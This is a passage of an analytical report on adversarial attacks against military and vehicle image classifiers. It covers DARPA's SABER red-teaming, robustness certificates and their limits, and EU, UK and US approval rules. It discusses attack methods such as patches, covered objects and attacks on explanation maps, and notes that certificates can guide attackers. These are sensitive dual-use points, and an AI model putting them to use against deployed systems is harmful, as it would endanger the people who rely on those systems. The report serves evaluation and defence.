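where $B$ is the system's performance without an attack and $N$ its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a normalised scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The goal for the last experiment is a score 40% above the first. If only performance counted, the team would reach that goal by reducing the vehicle to 50% of its normal speed after first reducing it to 70%.

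A better score can also mean that an attack has become quicker or cheaper but no stronger. For the drone, the slides define $N$ as the mission failure rate. That definition would lower the team's score when its attacks improved, so the formula presumably needs the mission success rate under attack. Anyone reading a SABER score should ask for its separate parts.

Two features of the design would fill gaps in the published physical trials, which have rarely tested either. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors, in answer to a bidder's question that mentions a ground vehicle with colour cameras and LiDAR and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA will also give the team different amounts of information about each system, to measure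 how much an attacker gains from knowing more.

Three contracts are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar, a website that collects government contract notices, lists a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

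If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground vehicle exercises would run from about June 2026 to early 2027, and the drone exercises would end in late 2027. No results seem to be public as of December 2026. Some may never be, because Bastian's outline of the programme lists part of the work as classified. For now, SABER is evidence that the US military considers the question open, but not that any particular system is safe or vulnerable.

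### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known report of a possible attack on military image recognition concerns car tyres. Satellite pictures that CNN published in September 2023 show tyres on top of Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels air base. A NATO military official told CNN that the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones, but did not know whether they would have any effect.

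A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation at a public event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top of its wings. The defence news site The War Zone reported this as US military confirmation that the tyres are meant to confuse weapons that compare sensor images with stored pictures.

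The pictures show that the tyres were on the aircraft. Moore's statement is good evidence that a senior US technology official thought they could interfere with image recognition. But Moore is not reported to have described a test or a particular weapon, and Central Command covers the Middle East and Central Asia, not Russia. Russia does not seem to have explained the tyres publicly, and there is no public evidence that the tyres have made a weapon miss. The two officials' explanations are compatible, since a layer of rubber could serve both purposes.

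Even if the tyres do confuse a model, they may not be an adversarial example of the kind researchers study, since nobody has shown that their arrangement was computed against a model. Covering part of an object can be enough to disturb a detector, as random patches did in the digital tests on overhead images. That possibility makes the tyres more relevant to someone approving a recognition system, because an opponent who needs neither access to the model nor expertise is more plausible than one who has both. A test set for such a system should therefore include crudely covered objects as well as optimised patterns.

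### Why a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence

There seems to be no confirmed public report of an adversarial pattern defeating a military classifier in use or causing a road accident. A supplier might cite this as evidence that the risk is small. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attack would be to become public.

On the road, a successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake. If a car fails to show a stop sign, the driver has little reason to suspect the stickers on the sign, and the car may not save the image. Manufacturers may also prefer to stay anonymous, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study. In war, the side whose weapon missed may not know why, and if it does, it has good reason to keep the weakness secret. The side that fooled the weapon also has reason to keep quiet, since publicity would lead its opponent to fix the fault.

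If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 60% chance that none of ten such attacks became public. If someone initially thought ten attacks and no attacks were equally likely, the absence of reported incidents should lower their probability of ten attacks only from 50% to 37%.

The lack of reports is not evidence of hidden attacks either. There may have been very few attacks, because few systems act on a classifier's output alone and attackers have simpler methods. Public information is not enough to determine whether attacks were rare or went unnoticed.

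Operators could make their records more informative by keeping the images behind unexplained errors and having someone examine them. This might raise the chance of recognising an attack from 5% to 50%. The chance that ten attacks would all go unnoticed would then be about one in a thousand, so a record showing no attacks would be real evidence that few had succeeded.

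## Robustness certificates and what they prove

All the evidence so far comes from experiments, such as editing an image file or driving a car past a sign. A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within a given budget, including those nobody has tried. Around a CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 8/255 allows roughly $10^{3780}$ different image files, and a typical run of PGD tries only a few dozen of them.

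*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that attacks and proofs support different kinds of claim. Robust accuracy already allows for some successful attacks, so one more adversarial example doesn't contradict it, but a certificate for a particular image is false if anyone finds a single allowed perturbation that changes the answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, which means that a prediction can be stable even when the calculation fails to prove it.

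Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

### Passing ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to obtain such a proof. The program starts with the range of values that the attacker may give each pixel, then works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Take a picture with two pixel values and a network with two hidden units:

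$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$$

The classifier answers "vehicle" when $m$ is positive. For a picture with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the hidden units output 1.0 and 0.2, so $m$ is 0.5. These are the ranges for two perturbation budgets:

| | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
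| $h_1$ | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.50 |
| $m$, calculated range | 0.10 to 0.90 | −0.10 to 1.00 |
| $m$, true range | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

With a budget of 0.10, $m$ stays positive, so the picture has a certificate. With a budget of 0.15, the calculated range of $m$ includes negative values and the proof fails, although the answer is stable. This happens because the method combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires a low $x_1$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires a high $x_1$, and no picture has both.

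Every layer adds errors of this kind, so the ranges in a deep network can become too wide to prove anything. Developers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow. Cullen and colleagues list this change to training as a drawback of the method, which they say also restricts the network's design and needs more time and memory as the network grows.

More exact methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, and split the problem into cases when a bound is too loose. If $h_2$ is on, it equals $x_1 - x_2$, and $m$ simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.3$, which is at least 0.20 for the larger budget. If $h_2$ is off, $m$ is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.3$, which is at least 0.40. Both lower bounds are positive, so the proof now succeeds. But there can be too many cases to check, because 30 units that could each be on or off give about a billion combinations.

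### The networks that verification tools can handle

Programs that search for such proofs compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in July. Thirteen tools tried to prove or refute properties of several hundred networks. The best tools ran on graphics processors and combined linear bounds with splitting into cases. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

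The tasks give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Network | Weights | Input values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

The results in the last row are less impressive than they look. VGG-16 was tested on only 18 tasks, and in some of them the attacker could change just one pixel. The transformers were cut-down versions with two or three layers, and the perturbation budget was 1/255.

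For one set of tasks, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with current methods for making networks verifiable, then ran the winning tool on 10,000 test pictures per network:

| Images and budget | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
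| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the tool left only 1.34% of the pictures undecided, so the network's accuracy under the worst allowed attack lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. No attack experiment can measure it so precisely. But the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under the strongest known attacks. The certified figure is low mainly because the network is weak, since the undecided pictures could add at most 1.34 percentage points. A developer has to choose between a network that is probably much more robust and one whose robustness is known almost exactly.

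The proofs also take a lot of computing time. For a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, 1,433 images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, a total of more than 16 days.

Eight of the thirteen verification tools at least once gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner had one such case, but the tool in fourth place had 94. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running it through the network. They have no such check for a claimed proof, so a false one is caught only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. Some tasks contain counterexamples hidden for this purpose. Ladner and colleagues also warn that many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the running program when two classes are nearly tied. A supplier who submits proofs should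 therefore name the tool and, if possible, confirm the results with a second one.

Few of these tasks describe changes in the physical world. One that does checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly, for example by 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the inside of the network. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

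$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and those two probabilities, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

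The proof works because moving the picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. In the worst case, the leading class's probability falls from 0.90 at the original picture to 0.75 at a distance of 0.3, and to 0.50 at a distance of 0.64, where the two classes tie.

This radius is small compared with the usual per-pixel budget. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image by

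$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

which is 19 times the certified distance. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.64 is less than half a step out of 255 per value. The certificate is more useful against concentrated changes, since it covers altering any single value by 0.64 of its range. It doesn't cover patches, because a patch over 2% of the image can move it by up to 55.

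Adding more noise increases the radius, but reaching 12.2 would take so much noise that no object would be recognisable. If all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, a certificate with 99.9% confidence would have a radius of about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 12.2 would therefore require a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

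The method's great advantage is that it works with almost any classifier. It needs many runs per image, but Cullen and colleagues point out that these can be split across many processors. Interval methods need only one pass, but it takes much more memory.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so it proves nothing about the product if the supplier deploys the original network without the noise and the vote. Because the program estimates the probabilities from samples, each certificate also has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

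### Limits on how fast the output can change

Other certificates rely on the Lipschitz constant $K$, an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input. If the sign of a score $f(x)$ decides between two classes, the predicted class stays the same within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$ around $x$. A score of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.3 when $K$ is 1, but 0.03 when $K$ is 10. With more than two classes, the radius depends on the winning score's lead over the runner-up, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the margin.

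Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $K$, but it is usually too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. No layer can then enlarge a perturbation, so the constant for the whole network is at most 1, however many layers it has. The certificate involves no sampling.

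Earlier networks of this type had stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt kept improving up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, the largest version classifies 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and provably keeps 41.2% correct within a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. For a version trained for a radius of 1, the corresponding figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. These are the best results so far for this type of certificate on ImageNet, but the radii are tiny. Changing every color value in a 224 × 224 image by 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, which is more than either radius.

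The results for small images are better. On CIFAR-10, a version trained with additional artificial images classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. The best adversarially trained model reaches 87.28% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, but that figure was measured by attacking the model and is not certified.

### Masks against patches

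Certificates against patches cover changes that are much more visible, because the defender can remove the patch by hiding part of the image. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. A test image is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 62.1% for patches covering 2% of the image.

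Suppose someone then adds a patch to that picture. If the first mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the right label whatever the second mask is. If the first mask misses the patch, the second masks cannot all give the same wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and restores the right label. PatchCleanser returns the label of a first mask for which all the second masks give the same label, so that label must be right.

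*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds with one, in which every possible patch is hidden by at least $k$ masks. With $k = 6$ and a vision transformer, it reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% for patches covering 2% of the picture. By its formula, this takes 1,176 masked copies of each picture.

There is reason to doubt the 75.5% figure. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover the patch, not whether the vote then produces the right label. The method accepts a unanimous answer. Otherwise it chooses a class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority class if there is none. Suppose $k$ is 1 and there are nine masks, one of which hides the patch and yields the right label. If the patch fools the classifier into giving the same wrong label on seven of the other eight masked copies, the right label appears twice and the wrong one seven times. No class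 appears exactly once, so the majority decides and the answer is wrong, even if all nine masked copies of the unaltered picture received the right label. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this. An approver should ask for a proof of the voting rule before relying on the figure.

### Certificates for explanation maps

Researchers have extended randomised smoothing from predictions to explanation maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) credits Levine and colleagues with the first such guarantee, in 2019. Levine and colleagues used a version of SmoothGrad that keeps only the largest entries of each noisy copy's map before averaging. They certified a minimum overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after an attack. For example, a certificate might guarantee that at least 60 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100 under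 any attack within the radius.

It is sensible to protect the overlap between the top pixels of the original and altered saliency maps, because ordinary distances between maps can mislead. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows two altered maps of the same picture. The one closer to the original map by the usual distance kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92%.

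Chen and colleagues therefore train networks to keep the top-ranked pixels in place. They measure the gap in importance between a top pixel $i$ and a lower-ranked pixel $j$, averaged over the straight path from the picture to a nearby one. They call this average the thickness $\Theta$ and prove that

$$\Theta \;\ge\; \big(I_i(x) - I_j(x)\big) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|$$

where $I$ is the importance of a pixel, $H$ describes how quickly that importance changes as the picture changes, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. If the gap is 0.3, the budget 0.1 and the difference between the rates 4, the average gap is at least 0.1. Training widens the gaps and reduces the rates of change, which takes less computation than adversarial training.

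This bound applies to the average gap along the path, so it does not certify an individual picture, despite the word "provable" in the title. An average gap of 0.1 is compatible with a gap of 0.2 along most of the path and −0.2 near the end, where the two pixels have swapped places. Chen and colleagues also bound the number of steps that a particular attack algorithm needs before it either swaps a pair of pixels or fails, but this does not show whether a swap is possible.

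Anani and colleagues give a separate guarantee for each pixel. Their program computes explanation maps for many noisy copies of the image and marks a pixel "important" in each map where it ranks in, say, the top quarter. If more than a chosen share $\tau$ of the copies agree about a pixel, the program certifies it as important or unimportant, with a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Otherwise it leaves the pixel uncertified. With a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.5 and $\tau$ of 0.9, the radius is again 0.64. An analyst can read the resulting map of certified pixels more easily than a single overlap score. The program treats the explanation method as a black box, and the researchers applied it to twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, a masking method, gave the best balance of stability, accurate location and faithfulness.

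The certificate guarantees only that no perturbation within the radius can turn a certified important pixel into an unimportant one, or the reverse. A perturbation can still leave the pixel without a certified label. If 91% of the copies mark a pixel as important, a perturbation of size 0.5 could reduce that share to 63%. Most copies would still agree, but the share would be below the threshold of 0.9, so the pixel would disappear from the certified map. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed map, not to the single map that an ordinary explanation tool produces.

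The certificate also does not show that the map is faithful. A map identical for every picture would get certificates for all its pixels at any radius. Anani and colleagues test faithfulness separately, by deleting the pixels certified as important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. They also arrange pictures of different classes in a grid and check whether the map for one class falls on the right picture. These measurements are useful, but they prove nothing about how the classifier reached a particular answer.

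*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the same approach to circuits, the internal components of a network that handle a particular concept. Its guarantee covers small edits to the set of example pictures used to find the circuit, not changes to the picture the network is classifying.

### Can an attacked picture carry a certificate?

Cullen and colleagues argue that users will read more into a certificate than it proves. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class stays the same, but that class may be wrong. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every picture to the same class with a probability of 0.75. With noise of 0.5, every picture would get a certified radius of 0.34, even though the classifier would be useless.

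The same is true of a picture that someone has already attacked. Suppose a picture of a tank lies 0.3 from a flat boundary between "tank" and "truck", and an attacker moves it 1.0 straight across that boundary. The altered picture is 0.7 inside the wrong class, so its certificate could have a radius of 0.7, more than twice the original's. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked pictures may tend to have smaller certificates, since they often lie near a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. In their view, a missing certificate is the only reliable information for an operator.

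They add that certificates can help an attacker, because the radius shows where not to look for adversarial examples. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade organisations to neglect other security measures. They consider the objection that even a limited improvement is worth having, and reply that false confidence could cancel it out.

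This critique does not affect certified accuracy, which is measured on test pictures whose true labels are known and does not count stable but wrong predictions. If a model has a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test pictures, no attacker who stays within the budget can push its average accuracy on similar pictures below 60%, give or take one percentage point. Cullen and colleagues themselves say that the usual interpretation of a certificate holds when the true class is known.

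This puts an upper limit on the average risk, which attack experiments cannot do. But an attacker may be able to choose when to attack. If each picture has a 60% chance of being protected, an attacker with ten independent pictures to choose from has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that isn't. The limit also fails if the pictures in use differ from the test pictures, or if the attacker exceeds the budget.

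When a system in use receives a picture, the value of a certificate depends on whether anything limits the attacker. Suppose an attacker can move a picture by at most 0.5, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64. The unaltered picture must then lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. The label can still be wrong, but only if the model would also have mislabelled the unaltered picture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes this as the standard way to use certificates, with the system refusing to answer when there is none. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the attacker has a known limit. The attacker in the tank example could obtain a certificate for the wrong label only by moving the picture further than the certified radius.

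Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, put this reasoning into practice for patches. Earlier masking defences could recover the right label from an attacked picture but couldn't issue a certificate for it, because the masks that hide the patch and the picture as received lead to different labels. MRCert uses up to four masks at once, which lets it allow for the patch that may already be there and for one more. The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches of two sizes. The table shows how often MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for a picture whose patch had fooled the undefended classifier, and its certified accuracy on unaltered pictures:

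| Patch | Attacked pictures | Unaltered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 pixels square, 0.5% of the image | 35.1% | 57.8% |
| 32 pixels square, 2% of the image | 24.8% | 39.5% |

The comparable masking defence issued no certificates for such attacked pictures at either size. MRCert's proof applies only if the attacker uses a single patch no larger than the stated size and the classifier was right about the unaltered picture. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the original prediction was wrong, an attacked picture can get a certificate for a wrong label, which is also Cullen and colleagues' point. Checking a picture takes about 2.4 seconds on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a moving vehicle without much more computing power.

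The critique is therefore strongest against showing certificates to operators as a sign that an answer is right, especially on a road or battlefield, where nobody limits how much an attacker can change the image. It is much weaker against using certified accuracy as one piece of evidence before approval. An approver can also ask what share of certificates belong to wrong answers, which certified accuracy leaves out. If a model issues certificates for 6,400 of 10,000 unaltered test images and is right about 6,000 of those, one certificate in 16 belongs to a wrong answer even without an attack.

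### Proving the prediction and the map together

A certificate for the prediction rules out attacks within its radius that change the prediction, such as ADV², but not attacks that change only the explanation map. Anani and colleagues' certificate covers only the map, so a system that displays both the prediction and the map needs a certificate for each.

In principle, the same noisy copies of an image could be used to certify both the predicted class and its explanation. Each copy would contribute one vote for a class and one map for the pixel votes. Both guarantees would hold up to the smaller of the two radii. If each were correct with 99.9% confidence, both would be correct together with at least 99.8% confidence. However, neither guarantee would show that the pixels certified as important decided the vote on the class.

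A requirement for certified explanation maps should also include a prediction radius at least as large as the map's. If the map's certificate has a radius of 0.64 and the prediction's has a radius of 0.2, a perturbation of size 0.4 might change the answer from "tank" to "truck", even though the proof guarantees that no pixel certified as important becomes unimportant. The operator could then see much the same map with the wrong label.

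## What regulators and defence ministries require before approval

Each authority's rules determine whether certificates, attack results or explanation maps are enough for approval, and these rules differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding law, although its main requirements do not apply yet. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published draft specifications. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy binds its own staff, and a presidential memorandum directs US agencies. Use of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary.

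### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements are for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services. Annex I lists products already covered by EU safety rules, and AI built into them can also count as high-risk. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products in section A of Annex I (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

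Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Its fifth paragraph covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. According to the 2024 wording, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

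These paragraphs of Article 15 set no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy. A supplier who tested at 4/255 and one who tested printed patches could both claim to comply, and "where appropriate" lets a supplier argue that some measures are unnecessary. The article instead tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The delay also gives the EU's standardisation committee time to finish its standards. A supplier who follows the published standards will be presumed to conform, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), so the standards may matter more in practice than the article itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in the provisions and offers its analysis as a guide for those standards.

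Two other articles deal with explanations. Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Neither article requires an explanation map. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what an overseer might take into account, so clear instructions and a well-calibrated confidence score might be enough for some uses.

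It is debatable whether the EU AI Act protects explanations from attack. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". An explanation map is arguably an output, so a regulator could decide that this requirement covers it. But the adversarial input Article 15 describes is one that makes the model err, and a perturbation that changes only the map leaves the predicted class correct. The wording also doesn't fit a supplier who trains a network to produce false maps, because the supplier is not a third party.

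Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same classifier to a civilian agency, the Act applies to that use, but the requirements for high-risk systems apply only if the use falls under one of the two annexes. Defence ministries in the EU therefore need their own rules. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* is one source of guidance, and it states in its annex on risks that adversarial attacks can compromise deep learning systems.

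### Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which are in section B of Annex I. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors. EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, is the first step in aviation. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the part of the Act containing Articles 13 to 15, that should maintain the current level of safety.

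Consultation on the proposal ran from November 2025 to February 2026. EASA's plan for the whole task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, has two further stages, which adapt the rules for particular parts of aviation. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from airworthiness and drones to ground handling. The work builds on an EASA concept paper about machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. That paper treats explanations for engineers separately from explanations for operators, and it covers security threats specific to machine learning. The proposal does not bind applicants, and even after adoption they can usually propose their own way of showing that they meet an EASA specification.

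Existing standards fit image classifiers badly. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can identify which of a classifier's weights implement a requirement such as "recognise a runway".

For cars, the voluntary standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and another, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a working function reaches its limits, such as when a camera faces a low sun. Deliberate attacks are treated as a cybersecurity matter under UN Regulation 155, which is binding in the EU and other places that apply it. A stop sign with stickers on it fits none of these categories well, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned and nobody has broken into its software.

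The 2024 Act lists medical devices in section A of Annex I, so Article 15 would apply to them directly from August 2028. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance includes model evasion among the threats that makers of AI-enabled devices should consider.

### The UK Ministry of Defence

UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is the most specific of the published defence policies discussed here. It explicitly covers software that detects and recognises objects in surveillance imagery. It isn't a law, but the word "must" marks a compulsory requirement for ministry staff, and "should" marks recommended good practice. These are the main requirements on attack and explanation:

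| Subject | Requirement | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | "Analysis for reasonable security threats and vulnerabilities" in the intended operating context | must |
| Misleading inputs | Security analyses cover attacks that induce "an incorrect output due to a misleading input" | must |
| Attack surface | Designers minimise it "insofar as is reasonably practicable" | should |
| Known weaknesses | Staff report "all remaining known vulnerabilities" to the risk owner | must |
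| Understanding | Staff work out what "level of understanding" each group of people needs | must |
| Explanations | Models have "context appropriate interpretability", including explanations of their output | should |

Under the policy, addressing attacks is therefore compulsory, while providing explanations is good practice. The ministry's reason is that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person can follow, and that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". It therefore calls testing critically important.

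No clause in the policy requires explanations to withstand attack. A project team could read "incorrect output" as including a false explanation map, but it doesn't have to. The duty to report weaknesses also covers only known ones. A supplier who never attacks the prediction and the map together has nothing to report about such attacks, so an approver should ask for a list of all the attacks the supplier tried, with the successful ones marked.

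Like the AI Act, *JSP 936* sets no numerical performance targets. Each project must set its own and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The ministry describes the policy as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot comply with a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. Part 2 of the policy should help with this, but a tool for project teams built with the ministry's research laboratory lists it as unavailable to the public.

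Who must approve a project depends on its remaining ethical risk. Cases rated critical go to one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers, while moderate and minor ones stay within the part of the ministry that runs the project. The rating is based on the assumption that the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If a team counts an explanation map as a safeguard and the map fails under attack, the rating will be too low, and someone too junior may make the decision.

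### The United States

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robustness here means maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This definition is broader than robust accuracy, and it doesn't set a perturbation budget or mention an opponent. However, the memorandum's definition of incident response does include adversarial attacks.

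The memorandum never mentions explainability. The closest concept it includes is controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. An agency could meet that requirement by tracking error rates, without explaining individual answers.

The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for evaluating and verifying AI. White House officials will review these methods, some of which may be classified. A public version would show whether the government tests models against attackers who adapt to the models' defences.

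*DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the current public version of the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets. The original 2012 directive already listed "jamming, spoofing, decoys" among the possible causes of a failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The 2023 version calls for realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, though this requirement does not extend to explaining each classification.

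The memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. As of December, the department seems not to have publicly announced one, though it may have issued it without an announcement. Senator Gallego (2026) warned in June that the short deadline raised doubts about the analysis behind the update, and that foreign adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems".

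The directive may not apply to an image classifier that only flags vehicles for an analyst, because the classifier is not itself a weapon, even if a commander later uses the analyst's report to choose a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update is an opportunity to tighten the definitions.

Enforcing any policy also takes staff. The Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

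NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, sets no requirements, but a contract can use its terms to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The taxonomy's main categories for classifiers are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Attacks that change only the explanation have no main category, so an authority that copied the list into a contract could easily leave them out.

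### An assurance case for a vehicle classifier

Suppose a defence ministry wants a classifier that searches aerial images and flags vehicles for an analyst, who checks each flag and decides whether to report it. The supplier's assurance case might rest on four claims, with figures chosen here for illustration:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: the classifier finds 95% of vehicles | An independent test on images from the intended sensor, heights and seasons | Unfamiliar terrain or vehicles |
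| Robustness: at most 10% of attacks with a patch of up to 3 square metres succeed | Adaptive attacks, printed patches and, where possible, certificates | Larger patches, camouflage or a different camera |
| Explanations: analysts who see the map reject 90% of false flags caused by attacks | A controlled trial with analysts | Attacks that also control the map |
| Remaining risk: the errors that get through are acceptable | The first three claims, plus the likely number of attacks and the harm from each | Wrong assumptions about the enemy |

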